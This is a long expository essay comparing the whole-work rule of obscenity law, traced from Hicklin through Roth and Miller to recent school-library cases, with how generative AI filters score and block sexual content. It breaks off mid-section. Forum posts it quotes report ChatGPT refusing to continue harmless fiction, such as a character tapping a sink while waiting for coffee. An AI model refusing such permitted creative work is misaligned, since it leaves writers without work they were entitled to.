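# Judging sexual content by the passage or by the whole: obscenity law and the filters on generative AI

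## Obscenity tests and AI content filters: the background

Courts that apply obscenity law and companies that run filters on generative AI both have to decide how much sexual material to judge at once. Suppose a writer asks a language model for a 5,000-word story about two sisters selling the family farm. Near the middle, one sister, an adult, spends a night with the auctioneer in a scene of 150 explicit words, 3% of the text. A filter checks the story before the writer sees any of it, gives that scene a high score for sexual content and blocks the whole story, including the 4,850 words outside the scene.

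Commercial services do work this way. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filters on the OpenAI models it offers through Azure, its cloud service. When a filter catches an answer that was due to arrive in one piece, the customer normally receives no text, only a code that gives the content filter as the reason. In a forum thread, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a user of Google's testing site for developers complained that full answers now disappeared where the filter had earlier just stopped the generation, and that this ruined the site for fiction. Someone replied that AI Studio is not a creative writing platform and that the behaviour generally seemed to be working as intended.

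An American court trying the farm story for obscenity could not proceed this way. Since *Roth v. United States* (1957), American courts have had to follow the whole-work rule, which requires a judge or jury to consider the work as a whole and read each passage in context. Some earlier courts followed the isolated-passage rule, from the English case *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868), which let them condemn an entire book for one obscene passage read alone. Whether the reasons for that change also apply to filters depends on what courts and filters each have to decide, and how they do it.

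### What obscenity law decides

Obscenity is a legal category much narrower than "sexually explicit". It covers the sexual material that the state may punish people for distributing. In the United States, the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects most pornography, at least for adults, according to MTSU's *Obscenity and Pornography*, an encyclopedia entry by the law professor David Hudson.

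The leading test today is the three-part test from *Miller v. California* (1973). The average person, applying current community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to the "prurient interest", roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The work must show, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines. Finally, the work as a whole must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A prosecutor has to prove all three parts, so a book with serious value is not obscene, however explicit it is.

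Sex as a subject is therefore no offence. FindLaw's *First Amendment Limits* explains that the court in *Roth* already distinguished sex from obscenity, and that a depiction of sex in art, literature or science does not by itself cost the work its protection. The farm story, with its one scene, would almost certainly be safe from prosecution. (Sexual material involving children is a separate category, with no constitutional protection either, and the law treats it differently.)

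### How a filter reaches its verdict

A language model writes the story one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates which tokens are likely to come next, given the prompt and the prefix (the part of the answer produced so far). It then picks one and adds it to the prefix. The farm story takes perhaps 6,500 steps.

The filter is usually a separate program built around a classifier. A classifier takes a stretch of content and returns a score for how likely it is to belong to a category, here sexual content. Many classifiers are themselves language models, and one that checks another model's prompts or answers is usually called a guard model. The operator sets a threshold *t*, and the filter acts when the score *s* is at least *t*.

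The moderation service that OpenAI offers to developers is a typical example. Its "sexual" category covers content meant to arouse sexual excitement, such as a description of sexual activity, and content that promotes sexual services, but excludes sex education and wellness. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category and an overall result of "flagged" or not. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Often, therefore, one company scores the content and another decides whether to block it.

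OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that the input *contains* content in the category. The score does not measure how explicit the content is, though it is easy to misread that way. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who was checking images asked whether a sexual score of 50% and above meant "basically pornography or a woman in a short skirt". For a long text, the definition means that a short passage can justify a high score. A classifier could be right to give the whole 5,000-word farm story a score close to 1 because it contains a description of sexual activity, even though hardly any of the story concerns sex.

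Microsoft's filters rate content by severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, they block sexual content rated medium or high, in both prompts and answers. Microsoft rates sex scenes "in fictional and artistic contexts" as low, provided they are not extremely graphic, and explicit, graphic descriptions of sexual activity as medium. Its example of medium content is a seven-word sentence in which a narrator reports a simultaneous climax. The default filter would block that sentence on its own. If the sentence appeared in a novel, the fictional context might lower its rating to low, or its explicitness might keep it at medium. The definitions do not settle which.

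Customers can change the threshold. Microsoft lets them choose separate settings for prompts and answers, though they need the company's approval to turn the filter off. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such controls, reports that Google's cloud service also has a category for sexually explicit content, with a choice of five blocking thresholds. The labels on these settings can be misleading. Microsoft's "low" setting is the most restrictive, because it catches everything of low severity and above, but the company's guardrails overview wrongly calls it the least restrictive.

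At any threshold, the filter will flag some acceptable content (false positives) and miss some unacceptable content (false negatives). Suppose a leaflet on breast examination scores 0.6 and a coyly worded advertisement for an escort scores 0.5, and the operator wants to allow the leaflet and block the advertisement. A threshold of 0.4 blocks both, and a threshold of 0.7 allows both. No threshold gets both right, because the classifier has ranked them in the wrong order. OpenAI also warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content.

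Whether the blocked farm story is a false positive depends on the operator's policy. The block is correct if the policy forbids any explicit scene, but wrong if it forbids pornography and allows novels with sex in them. A better classifier for single scenes would not correct that error, since the scene really is explicit. The error would lie in how the filter uses its classification of the scene to classify the story. A filter can score an answer as a whole, or it can split the answer into fragments, score each one and combine the scores by an aggregation rule. It can also check the answer once it is complete (full-output moderation) or while the model is still producing it (streaming moderation).

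### Four places to filter

A company can filter sexual content out of the training data, screen prompts, have the model refuse requests and screen outputs. Large products combine several of these methods. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, calls the general strategy defence-in-depth: every safeguard is imperfect, and a second one may catch what the first misses.

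Filtering the training data means removing material before the model learns from it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for an image generator, describes classifiers that help keep harmful and explicit material out of the data. Training sets are so large, however, that developers can hardly be sure of finding everything. Bengio and colleagues also point to evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Writing a sex scene is presumably closer to producing offensive text than to developing weapons.

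A prompt filter uses a classifier to check the request before the model answers it. If a prompt scores over the threshold, Microsoft's service returns an error message, and the user has to change the request and try again. This check would not have stopped the farm story, because the writer asked only for two sisters and an auction, and the model added the night with the auctioneer.

The model itself may also refuse a request. Developers train models to turn down certain requests, commonly by using people's ratings of the model's answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. A refusal that comes from training involves no separate classifier, so there is no score to inspect or threshold to adjust.

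Users often cannot tell whether a model has refused a request or a filter has blocked it. In the OpenAI forum thread *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, a user called Ledrake complained that since about 7 October 2025 ChatGPT had stopped distinguishing fiction from real intent. Another writer in the thread described a bored character dancing her fingers along the edge of a sink while she waited for coffee, and reported that a customised version of ChatGPT declined to continue "with intimacy". These are users' own accounts, and they do not establish which safeguard was responsible.

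Last, a classifier checks the model's output. Sometimes the service identifies this stage. In *API Issue*, also on OpenAI's forum, a developer posted an error message from an image request that gave the moderation stage as "output" and the category as "sexual". What happens after a flag varies. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a study in which people compared answers from AI assistants, ran every answer through OpenAI's moderation classifier before participants saw it. If the classifier flagged an answer, the software withheld it and had the model generate new ones until one passed. With that system, the writer would still have received a farm story, but a different one, probably without the auctioneer's night.

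The output check is the main concern here because it is the part of a filter that most resembles a court judging a book. Unlike a prompt check, which has only a request to evaluate, it evaluates a generated text, so the filter's designer has to decide whether to judge individual passages or the whole.

### Unit, audience and standard

People arguing over sexual content tend to mix up three questions: how much material to judge at once (the unit of judgement), whose reaction counts (the audience), and how much is too much (the standard).

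The unit of judgement is the stretch of material that a verdict covers. For the farm story it could be a word, a sentence, the scene, the story or the whole conversation between writer and model. The choice of unit determines how much context is available. Microsoft advises customers who get an unexpected rating to check whether missing context, such as the fact that a text is fiction, would change the interpretation. A classifier that receives only the scene lacks most of that context.

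Whose reaction counts is a separate question from whether to judge a passage or the whole work. Under the *Hicklin* test, courts considered a publication's possible effect on people "whose minds are open to such immoral influences"; *Roth* replaced them with the average person. MTSU treats the reliance on isolated passages and the focus on the most susceptible readers as two distinct faults of the old test. *Roth* addressed both at once, so the two changes can easily be mistaken for a single reform. Companies also adjust for audience. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for users it identifies as 13 to 17 years old, with tighter limits on explicit sexual content.

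The standard determines where the line falls for a given unit and audience. In *Miller*, the defendant, who sold pornography by mail order, wanted one standard for the whole nation. Freedom Forum's *Is Obscenity Protected by the First Amendment?* recounts how Chief Justice Warren Burger rejected the idea on the ground that the Constitution did not oblige people in Maine or Mississippi to accept what people in Las Vegas or New York City would tolerate. But the Supreme Court held in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) that community standards do not govern the serious-value part of the test. A filter's standard is set by its category definition and threshold rather than by a community.

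Each of the three can change without the others. A court could read a whole novel and still judge it by its effect on a child, and a company could raise its filter's threshold while still scoring each scene separately. The higher threshold might let the auctioneer's scene through, but it would then also allow the same 150 words with no story around them, or forty such scenes in a row. The filter can treat the scene differently because of its context only if it scores a larger unit.

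Ledrake's post includes requests for both kinds of change, an adult mode for verified users and filtering by context instead of blocking by words. The adult mode would change the audience and probably the standard, but not the unit of judgement. OpenAI has considered such a mode for ChatGPT but had set no launch date as of September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article. The subject here is the unit of judgement, and audience and standard matter only where they affect it.

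The whole-work rule does not legally bind AI content filters. The First Amendment restrains the state, and the tests for obscenity determine what the state may punish. A private company may decline to produce lawful material, and OpenAI's present limits on erotica in ChatGPT are largely a choice of this kind. A company that distributed obscene material could be prosecuted. That risk gives it a reason to block some material, but it does not give users a right to the rest. The law is still useful as a source of reasoning, because judges had to explain in writing why one passage should not condemn a book. Their reasons may apply equally to a story from a language model, or they may depend on features that only books and trials have.

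## The isolated-passage rule and why courts gave it up

*Regina v. Hicklin*, the English case most closely tied to the isolated-passage rule, concerned an anti-Catholic pamphlet called *The Confessional Unmasked*. Henry Scott, a metal broker in Wolverhampton, sold it at cost for the Protestant Electoral Union, a small group that campaigned against public funding for training Irish priests. In 1867 police seized 252 copies from him, and two magistrates, one of them Benjamin Hicklin, ordered their destruction under the Obscene Publications Act of 1857. *The Case of ‘The Confessional Unmasked’*, an 1868 report of the proceedings, therefore calls the appeal *Scott v. Justices of Wolverhampton*.

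Scott first appealed to the Recorder, the judge of the borough court, who found that about half of the pamphlet was obscene and that the other half, which discussed doctrine, was not. The Recorder still cancelled the order, because Scott had meant to expose what he saw as the errors of the Catholic Church, not to corrupt anybody. In April 1868 the Court of Queen's Bench overruled him. Lord Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn asked whether the material tended "to deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences" and who might get hold of it. He was sure that this pamphlet did.

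### Whether *Hicklin* states the rule

Cockburn did not say that one obscene passage condemns a book, and he had no reason to, because the Recorder had found half of the pamphlet obscene. The judges had to decide whether a good motive excused the sale, and Cockburn answered that it did not.

At least one politician of the time also saw motive as the issue. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the MP George Whalley raised the case in 1877. He wanted the government to confine the Act to works written solely to corrupt the young, as its sponsor, Lord Campbell, had promised. He did not ask how much of a publication a court should read.

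Still, Cockburn's words could easily be read as an isolated-passage rule. He applied his test to "the matter charged as obscenity", which can mean a whole book or just the lines a prosecutor picks out. Scott's lawyer had pointed out that many respected works of literature contain immodest passages. Cockburn agreed, and added that some of those works might also have been open to prosecution. He did not suggest that the rest of such a book would protect it.

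### A sexual pamphlet made from theology

The pamphlet is good evidence of what happens to passages when somebody takes them out of a book. Katherine Mullin's *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked* (2018) describes it as 76 pages of extracts from Catholic theology manuals that taught priests how to hear confessions, chiefly those by Alfonso de Liguori and Peter Dens. The Latin was on the left, a lively English translation was on the right, and indignant editorial remarks were in between.

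The pamphlet's first half deals with the secrecy of the confessional and is fairly dry. The second turns to sexual sins, beginning with questions for young people about dress and kissing and ending with detailed questions about what married couples do in bed. Mullin writes that the compiler "edited theology into erotica", and she notes that the pamphlet follows the order one of the manuals recommended to confessors, from less shameful matters to more shameful ones.

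Every extract came from a work written to train priests. Selecting and arranging the extracts gave the collection a sexual character that the manuals did not have. Translating the Latin into plain English and selling the pamphlet in the street added to that character. A reader of Dens in Latin was probably a seminarian, but anyone with a shilling could buy the pamphlet. By 1867 the Protestant Electoral Union was advertising the 61,000th copy.

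Historians disagree about what the pamphlet was for. Some accept the Protestant Electoral Union's account of itself as a body of sincere evangelicals. Mullin thinks the Union was running a profitable trade in titillation under a religious cover. If she is right, a court could also have condemned *The Confessional Unmasked* under the whole-work rule, because the sexual half sold the pamphlet and the order of the extracts made it arousing. The court in *Hicklin* would then have neither stated the isolated-passage rule nor needed it.

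### From marked passages to a rule

American trial judges introduced the rule about ten years later. In November 1878 the publisher D. M. Bennett posted a copy of *Cupid's Yokes*, a 23-page attack on marriage, to an address in Granville, New York. Federal law made it a crime to mail an obscene book. At the trial, *United States v. Bennett* (1879), the prosecutor marked passages, read them to the jury and rested his case. The defence offered to read out the whole pamphlet, and the prosecutor objected.

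Applying the isolated-passage rule, the judge told the jurors that they had only to decide whether the marked passages were obscene, lewd or indecent, and that it was their duty to convict if any of them was. He gave them a version of Cockburn's test to apply to each passage, and they found Bennett guilty.

Bennett's lawyers had asked for a different instruction, that the character of the words depended on their context and on "the scope and purpose of the whole essay". The judge refused to give it, and three judges later upheld him. Their reasoning changed the *Hicklin* rule. Cockburn had held that a seller's good motive is no defence. The three judges concluded that an author's purpose in using an indecent word is irrelevant too, and they dismissed the request about context with the same remark. But unlike a seller's motive, the way an essay uses a word is part of what the word means there,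 and a juror can learn it only by reading the essay.

The rule was slightly older than *Bennett*. Ezra Heywood, who wrote *Cupid's Yokes*, had already stood trial in Massachusetts for mailing it. The judge told the jury that a book "need not be obscene throughout the whole of its contents" to count as obscene, and that a part was enough.

By 1913 the federal trial courts had followed *Hicklin* for so long that Learned Hand felt bound by it, though he disliked it. In *United States v. Kennerley*, Hand (1913) ruled that the publisher Mitchell Kennerley should face a jury over the novel *Hagar Revelly*, since a jury could find pages 169 and 170 obscene under the *Hicklin* test. He added that the readers most open to corruption would be the ones to look up those two pages and forget "their setting and their relevancy to the book as a whole".

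He then explained why he thought the test was wrong. He doubted that people would keep calling material obscene if it was honestly relevant to expressing innocent ideas. To protect the readers most likely to misuse a book, he wrote, society would have to mutilate truth and beauty and reduce its treatment of sex to the level of "a child's library". He accepted that some writers would use a more generous rule as a cover for lewdness, but thought juries could deal with them. A jury acquitted Kennerley the following year.

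*Commonwealth v. Friede* (1930) shows how the rule worked on a long novel. Donald Friede, a New York publisher, sold a Boston policeman a copy of Theodore Dreiser's *An American Tragedy*, a two-volume novel of more than 800 pages. It follows a poor young man who gets a factory girl pregnant, plans to drown her and is executed. The prosecutor read selected passages to the jury. The judge would not let the defence show the jurors the rest of the novel, so they convicted Friede without knowing what the passages led to.

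The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction. It thought a trial would become unmanageable if someone had to read two volumes aloud. It also said a bookseller could not count on a young reader to read on from the offending passages to the tragic end, where their bad effect might wear off. The judges added that even if the novel was great and had a moral lesson, its hero's story would lose nothing essential without the passages.

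The statute favoured the prosecution because it punished the sale of a book "containing" indecent language. The Massachusetts legislature dropped that wording the same year, and the state's courts later read the change as requiring them to judge the whole book.

### *Ulysses*

The federal courts in New York had also begun to move away from the isolated-passage rule. In *United States v. Dennett* (1930), an appeal over a sex-education pamphlet, the judges looked to the work's dominant theme, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the *Hicklin* test. The case that made the change famous concerned James Joyce's *Ulysses*. The novel had no authorised American edition, partly because a New York court had convicted two magazine editors in 1921 for printing an instalment of it. Random House wanted to publish the novel, so in 1932 it arranged for customs officers to seize an imported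 copy and then contested the seizure.

Both sides agreed to do without a jury. Judge John Woolsey read all of *Ulysses* once, then reread the passages the government objected to several times. In December 1933 he ruled that the book was not obscene. He wrote that despite its frankness, he did not find in it "the leer of the sensualist". He also consulted two friends whose sexual instincts he considered average, without telling either about the other. Both told him that the novel, read in its entirety, did not excite lustful thoughts, and that they took it as a sad and powerful commentary on people's inner lives.

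Woolsey's two friends were a poor sample of the public. He had also changed two things at once, by reading the whole book and by asking about average readers instead of the most susceptible. The 1934 appeal decision shows more clearly what difference reading the whole book made. Judge Augustus Hand, joined by his cousin Learned, conceded that many long passages of *Ulysses* were "obscene under any fair definition". He still ruled for the book, because he held that the proper test was its dominant effect. To judge that effect, a court should ask whether the objectionable parts were relevant to the theme, and could consider what respected critics thought of the work. The third judge, Martin Manton, dissented. He thought the passages were enough to condemn the book and wanted to keep the *Hicklin* test.

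The majority and the dissenter agreed that the passages were obscene when read alone. They reached opposite verdicts because they disagreed about whether to judge the passages separately or the work as a whole.

### *Roth*

The *Ulysses* judges were interpreting a customs statute, and other courts did not have to follow them. Prosecutions of serious fiction continued. The First Amendment Encyclopedia lists a 1948 case over Edmund Wilson's *Memoirs of Hecate County* and a 1953 case over Henry Miller's *Tropic of Cancer*. In 1957 the Supreme Court made the whole-work rule a constitutional requirement.

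Samuel Roth, who had serialised *Ulysses* in the 1920s without Joyce's permission, sold erotic books and magazines by post from New York. He received five years in prison and a $5,000 fine for mailing obscene material, according to *Roth v. United States*, an edited text of the opinions by Gillman, Graber and Whittington. The Court heard his appeal together with David Alberts's, a Californian in the same business.

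Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, said that *Hicklin* let a court judge material by the effect of an isolated excerpt on particularly susceptible people. He reasoned that this test might cover material that dealt with sex legitimately, so it restricted free speech more than the Constitution allowed. The correct test, he wrote, was whether the average person, applying the community's present standards, would find that "the dominant theme of the material taken as a whole" appealed to prurient interest.

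Roth still lost, by six votes to three. The trial judge had already told the jurors to judge the books, pictures and circulars as a whole, in their entire context, and by their effect on the average person in the community. He added, "You are not to consider detached or separate portions in reaching a conclusion." Brennan approved the instruction. The whole-work rule does not protect a defendant whose material is pornographic throughout.

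Some justices also doubted that the whole-work rule would always help a serious book. Justice John Harlan thought many juries might find *Ulysses* obscene even under the new test, and wanted appeal judges to read the material for themselves. Justice William Douglas, in dissent, objected to any test that makes a book's legality depend on the thoughts it gives its readers, however much of the book the jury considers. Both were pointing to a limit of the rule, since jurors can read all of *Ulysses*, as it requires, and still dislike the book.

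### The argument against the rule

Taken together, these opinions contain an argument that starts from the claim that a passage's effect and point depend on what surrounds it. Sentences from a priest's manual became erotica in the new setting of *The Confessional Unmasked*. The *Ulysses* appeal involved the opposite effect, since passages that were obscene alone became part of a portrait of a mind when read within the novel.

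The argument from meaning, however, works against the isolated-passage rule only where the offence depends on the material's effect, purpose or value. A judge needs context to decide whether material *appeals to prurient interest*, because context can change what a sexual description is for and whether it arouses anyone. But if the law forbids material that *describes a sex act*, one sentence may be enough, since context doesn't change the fact that the description is there.

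Where context matters, a court that ignores it will condemn serious works. If a novel and a pornographic magazine share the same two pages, a judge who reads only those pages has to give both the same verdict, and so cannot ban the magazine without banning the novel. Cockburn more or less admitted this when he conceded that well-regarded works might be open to prosecution, and the convictions over Dreiser's novel and other works support the point.

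The rule also affects books that are never prosecuted. A publisher cannot know which pages someone will mark, so the safest course is to leave sex out. Hand feared this would hold books to the standard of a child's library. This effect is the hardest part of the argument to prove, because nobody can count the books that authors decided not to write, though the delay to *Ulysses* is one visible case. Its strength must also depend on how often the state prosecutes. Mullin found that *The Confessional Unmasked* first appeared in 1836 and sold for about three decades before anyone took it to court, and she concludes that mid-Victorian England tolerated more explicit print than historians have assumed.

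None of this would trouble someone who thought the lost passages were worthless. The Massachusetts judges in *Friede* were willing to assume that Dreiser's novel was excellent, but held that it did not need those passages. The answer to them has to be that candid writing about sex has value. Hand and Brennan both said so, and Brennan called sex "one of the vital problems of human interest and public concern". For American courts the First Amendment settles the point. Anyone who uses the argument outside constitutional law has to defend the value of such writing separately.

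The *Friede* court raised a better objection with its example of a young reader who puts the book down after the bad parts. Some people do read that way, and for them those parts are the whole book. A court can reply that the law should not be built around such readers. That reply is about the audience, so it raises the question of how far the two faults Brennan found in *Hicklin* depend on each other.

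### Two faults, four combinations

A court can judge a passage alone or the whole work, and it can consider the effect on the most susceptible reader or on the average person, which makes four possible tests. The farm story, whose only explicit scene is the auctioneer's, and a marriage manual that discusses sex soberly on every page show how the tests differ. Suppose the auctioneer's scene, read alone, would arouse both an average adult and a boy of thirteen. Suppose also that nearly all of the manual would excite the boy but none of it would arouse the adult.

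| | Most susceptible reader | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage read alone** | Farm story condemned, manual condemned | Farm story condemned, manual allowed |
| **Work taken as a whole** | Farm story allowed, manual condemned | Farm story allowed, manual allowed |

The top left cell is the test in *Bennett*, and the bottom right is the test in *Roth*. A court that replaced the most susceptible reader with the average person but still judged isolated passages would allow the manual and condemn the farm story. A court that read whole works but still judged them by their effect on the thirteen-year-old boy would allow the farm story and condemn the manual. A court would have to make both changes to allow both books.

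The Supreme Court in fact made the reforms separately, though only months apart. In *Butler v. Michigan*, in February 1957, it struck down a law that kept books from adults because they might corrupt the young. It replaced the rest of the *Hicklin* test in *Roth* that June. American law also still uses a version of the bottom left cell. Under the obscenity test for minors, a court takes the work as a whole but asks whether it is patently offensive for minors and whether it has serious value for them. (The measure of value is any reasonable minor, including a seventeen-year-old, which is a good deal milder than the most susceptible reader.)

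The farm story's entry in the bottom left cell is the least certain of the four because it assumes that the susceptible reader reads the whole story. If Hand was right, that reader goes straight to the auctioneer scene, and a court that asks how the story actually affects him ends up judging that scene alone. The two faults are logically separate, but in practice concern for the most susceptible reader tends to lead a court back to judging isolated passages.

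### School libraries and the single description

Some recent American laws on school libraries again judge a book by whether it contains a description of sex. Florida's HB 1069, a 2023 law, lets a parent or other county resident object to a school-library book because it "describes sexual conduct". The school must take the book off the shelf within five school days and keep it off until the district resolves the objection. If the district agrees that the book describes sexual conduct, it must withdraw the book for every age group it finds the book unsuitable for.

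Publishers, authors and parents challenged Florida's 2023 ban on school books that describe sexual conduct. In *Penguin Random House LLC v. Gibson*, Judge Carlos Mendoza of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held in August 2025 that the ban violated the First Amendment. Even on a narrow reading, he wrote, it would require schools to remove a book for a single sentence without considering the book's overall value. Before 2023, Florida schools had judged such books as a whole under the state's "harmful to minors" law, which follows the obscenity test for minors. Because that law already covered everything the state could ban as obscene, the new wording could only add books that were not obscene.

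Mendoza named 23 removed books that were not obscene in his view, including *Beloved*, *Slaughterhouse-Five*, *The Handmaid's Tale* and *The Splendid and the Vile*, a history of Churchill's first year as prime minister. He also could not tell how much description the law allowed, and suggested that it might reach a sentence saying that two characters "spent the night together". On that reading, the farm story would fail even if its writer cut the explicit scene and said only that the visit took place.

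The case provides some evidence of caution that the older cases lack. A school librarian testified that the state education department had told staff to "err on the side of caution" and that many of them removed books for fear of punishment. They were librarians, not authors, but they faced the choice that Hand had worried about and chose as he expected.

A similar law in Iowa has fared better. It bars school libraries from holding any material with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act", and one Iowa district asked ChatGPT which books contained them. In *Penguin Random House, LLC v. Robbins* (2026), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked the law. They treated a school library as part of the curriculum, so the law needed only a reasonable connection to a legitimate educational concern. In their view, the ban met that standard,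 and it was clear enough because Iowa law defines six kinds of sex act. The judges did not consider any of the books as a whole. *PRH, Iowa Safe Schools Petition Appeals Court* (op de Beeck, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs have asked the full court to rehear the case.

Other judges would give the state even more freedom. In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), judges of the Fifth Circuit reasoned that a public library's choice of books is the government's own speech, which the First Amendment does not restrict. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, attributes this view to a 10–7 majority, while Mendoza treated it as the view of only a plurality.

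None of these judges revived *Hicklin*. The Iowa law punishes no one for writing or selling a novel, and students can still buy the book or borrow it elsewhere. The courts disagree about whether a state must follow the reasoning of *Roth* when it chooses books for its own shelves. If it does not have to, it may exclude a book because of a single description, however badly that description represents the whole.

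Florida has appealed against Mendoza's decision. Twenty-one other states backed Florida in the Arkansas Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), and the Eleventh Circuit heard argument on 22 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is ‘Government Speech,’ Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026), the state accepted that its position would allow schools to remove an award-winning book over one sentence depicting sex. Florida also relied on *Hazelwood v. Kuhlmeier* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a student newspaper and the basis of the Iowa ruling. Caulder (2026) reported in *11th Circ. Mulls Whether High Court Ruling Backs Book Ban* that two of the judges hinted that *Hazelwood* might not directly apply. The appeal still appeared to be undecided in late October 2026.

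## What "taken as a whole" means and what counts as the whole

Under the whole-work rule, a court must consider everything in a work, but the rule does not settle how much one explicit part should count or where the work begins and ends. Either question can decide a case. American judges who agreed that they had to consider a whole magazine have disagreed about whether it was obscene, and the US Supreme Court has never said what counts as the whole of a website.

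### Four readings of the rule

A judge who has read the entire farm story can get from the auctioneer's scene to a verdict in at least four ways.

On the harshest reading of "taken as a whole," the judge reads each scene in context but condemns the whole story if any scene is obscene even there. This comes close to the isolated-passage rule, except that the judge knows what surrounds the scene and might think better of it for that reason.

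A judge could also ask what proportion of the work is sexual. The scene is only 3% of the farm story, so the story would pass under almost any limit.

A work's dominant theme is what it is mainly about or mainly appeals to, and a page count may not reveal it. In *Defining Obscenity*, an article from the late 1980s, the law professor R. George Wright compares a work to a ring that is mostly setting but whose value depends mainly on the gemstone.

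Finally, a judge could ask what the scene does in the story. Suppose that during the night the sister lets slip the lowest bid her family will accept, and the auctioneer uses it to cheat them. The scene then explains the ending. A scene that told the reader nothing about the plot or either character would have a weaker claim.

The table applies these readings to four works. The first is the farm story with the swindle. The second is the same story after a publisher has added 150 explicit words about two strangers who never appear again. The third is a pornographic novel with a quotation from Voltaire at the front. The fourth is a Bible with extremely obscene items inserted between its books, which one judge imagined in the Fifth Circuit's *Penthouse International, Ltd. v. Hinson McAuliffe* (1980), a federal appeal about magazines. The proportion column uses a limit of one half, and the explicit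 parts are assumed to be obscene even in context.

| | Any part | Proportion | Dominant theme | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Farm story** | Condemned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Farm story with the strangers** | Condemned | Allowed | Allowed | Condemned |
| **Pornographic novel with Voltaire** | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned |
| **Bible with obscene inserts** | Condemned | Allowed | Disputed | Condemned |

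The Bible is long, so the pornographic inserts make up a small share of that volume. The volume's dominant theme depends on whether a judge sees it as a Bible with some pornography added or as pornography packaged with a Bible. The Fifth Circuit would have treated it as a sham, an attempt to protect obscene material by surrounding it with something respectable.

### What *Miller* left open

The Supreme Court did not choose among these readings in *Miller v. California* (1973). The words "taken as a whole" appear in two of the three parts of its test, those on prurient interest and serious value. They are missing from the part that asks whether the work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. If *W* is the work and *p* is a part of it, the test works like this:

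*W* is obscene if *W* appeals to prurient interest, at least one *p* is patently offensive, and *W* lacks serious value.

A single passage can therefore satisfy the patent-offensiveness part. A prosecutor might prove that part for the farm story by reading out the auctioneer's scene, but he would still have to prove the other two parts for the story as a whole.

In *Miller*, the court also dropped the phrase "dominant theme", which it had used in the prurient-interest test in *Roth*, and did not replace it. A jury therefore has to decide whether a whole work "appeals" to prurient interest without being told whether that means mainly or only to some extent. States could be more precise; Georgia's obscenity statute, for example, asked whether the material *predominantly* appealed to that interest.

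*Miller* made a larger change to the part of the test about value. Since *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), prosecutors had needed to show that a work was "utterly without redeeming social value". In principle, one worthwhile part could save the whole work, so the any-part reading helped the defendant here. Under *Miller*, prosecutors had to show instead that the work as a whole lacked serious value.

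*United States v. Thevis* (1973) suggests how much that change mattered. The defendant had distributed twelve magazines before *Miller*, so the Fifth Circuit applied both tests and gave him the benefit of the more lenient one. Six of the magazines contained short stories and discussions of subjects such as censorship and the nude in art. Under *Memoirs*, this material kept them from being obscene, even though their main content was pictures that would have been obscene alone. Under *Miller*, all twelve were obscene. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assessing value across the whole work, because *Miller* also raised the required level of value.

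### What a part does for the rest

*Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972) contains the court's best-known warning against adding token material to make an obscene work seem acceptable as a whole. The court said that a quotation from Voltaire in the flyleaf of a book will not redeem an otherwise obscene publication. Wisconsin had convicted John Kois, the publisher of an underground newspaper, over pictures of a nude couple embracing and a piece called "Sex Poem".

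Kois won. The pictures accompanied an article about a photographer's arrest on obscenity charges and showed readers the sort of photograph involved. The court held that they were "rationally related" to the article and had to be judged with it. The poem appeared among other poems, and the court thought it had some marks of an attempt at serious art.

The court's treatment of both the Voltaire quotation and the pictures fits the function reading. The quotation would be irrelevant to the rest of the book, so it could not change the book's character. A judge could not fairly consider the pictures without the article because they were relevant to it.

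Canadian courts look more directly at the function of sexual material in a work. Canadian law treats a publication as obscene if the undue exploitation of sex is "a dominant characteristic" of it. In *R. v. Butler* (1992), a case against the owner of a Winnipeg shop that sold and rented pornographic videos, the Supreme Court of Canada explained what it called the "internal necessities" test, which applies once a judge has found material in a work that would be undue exploitation on its own. The judge then asks whether exploiting sex is the main object of the work, or whether the sexual material is essential to a wider artistic, literary or similar purpose. The idea came from an earlier Canadian decision that cleared *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

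The difficulty is the word "essential". The farm story's plot needs the sister to spend the night with the auctioneer, but it probably does not need 150 explicit words about it. The Massachusetts judges in *Friede* reasoned this way about *An American Tragedy*. A strict enough judge could use a necessity test to cut nearly any sex scene from nearly any novel. The Canadian court guarded against this by telling judges to resolve doubts in favour of free expression.

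The US Supreme Court has asked for a looser connection. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) concerned a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show minors, including films in which adults played teenagers. Images of real children are a separate matter. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected that one graphic scene in a serious film could lead to severe punishment without anyone asking about the film's value. He wrote that a work's artistic merit "does not depend on the presence of a single explicit scene". If the scene is part of the narrative, the work does not become obscene just because the scene might be offensive in isolation. Under that approach, the auctioneer's scene need only be part of the story, not essential to it.

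### Three judges and three magazines

The whole is easy to identify in a novel, which usually has one author and one plot and is bounded by its covers. A magazine also has covers, but the pieces inside may be unrelated.

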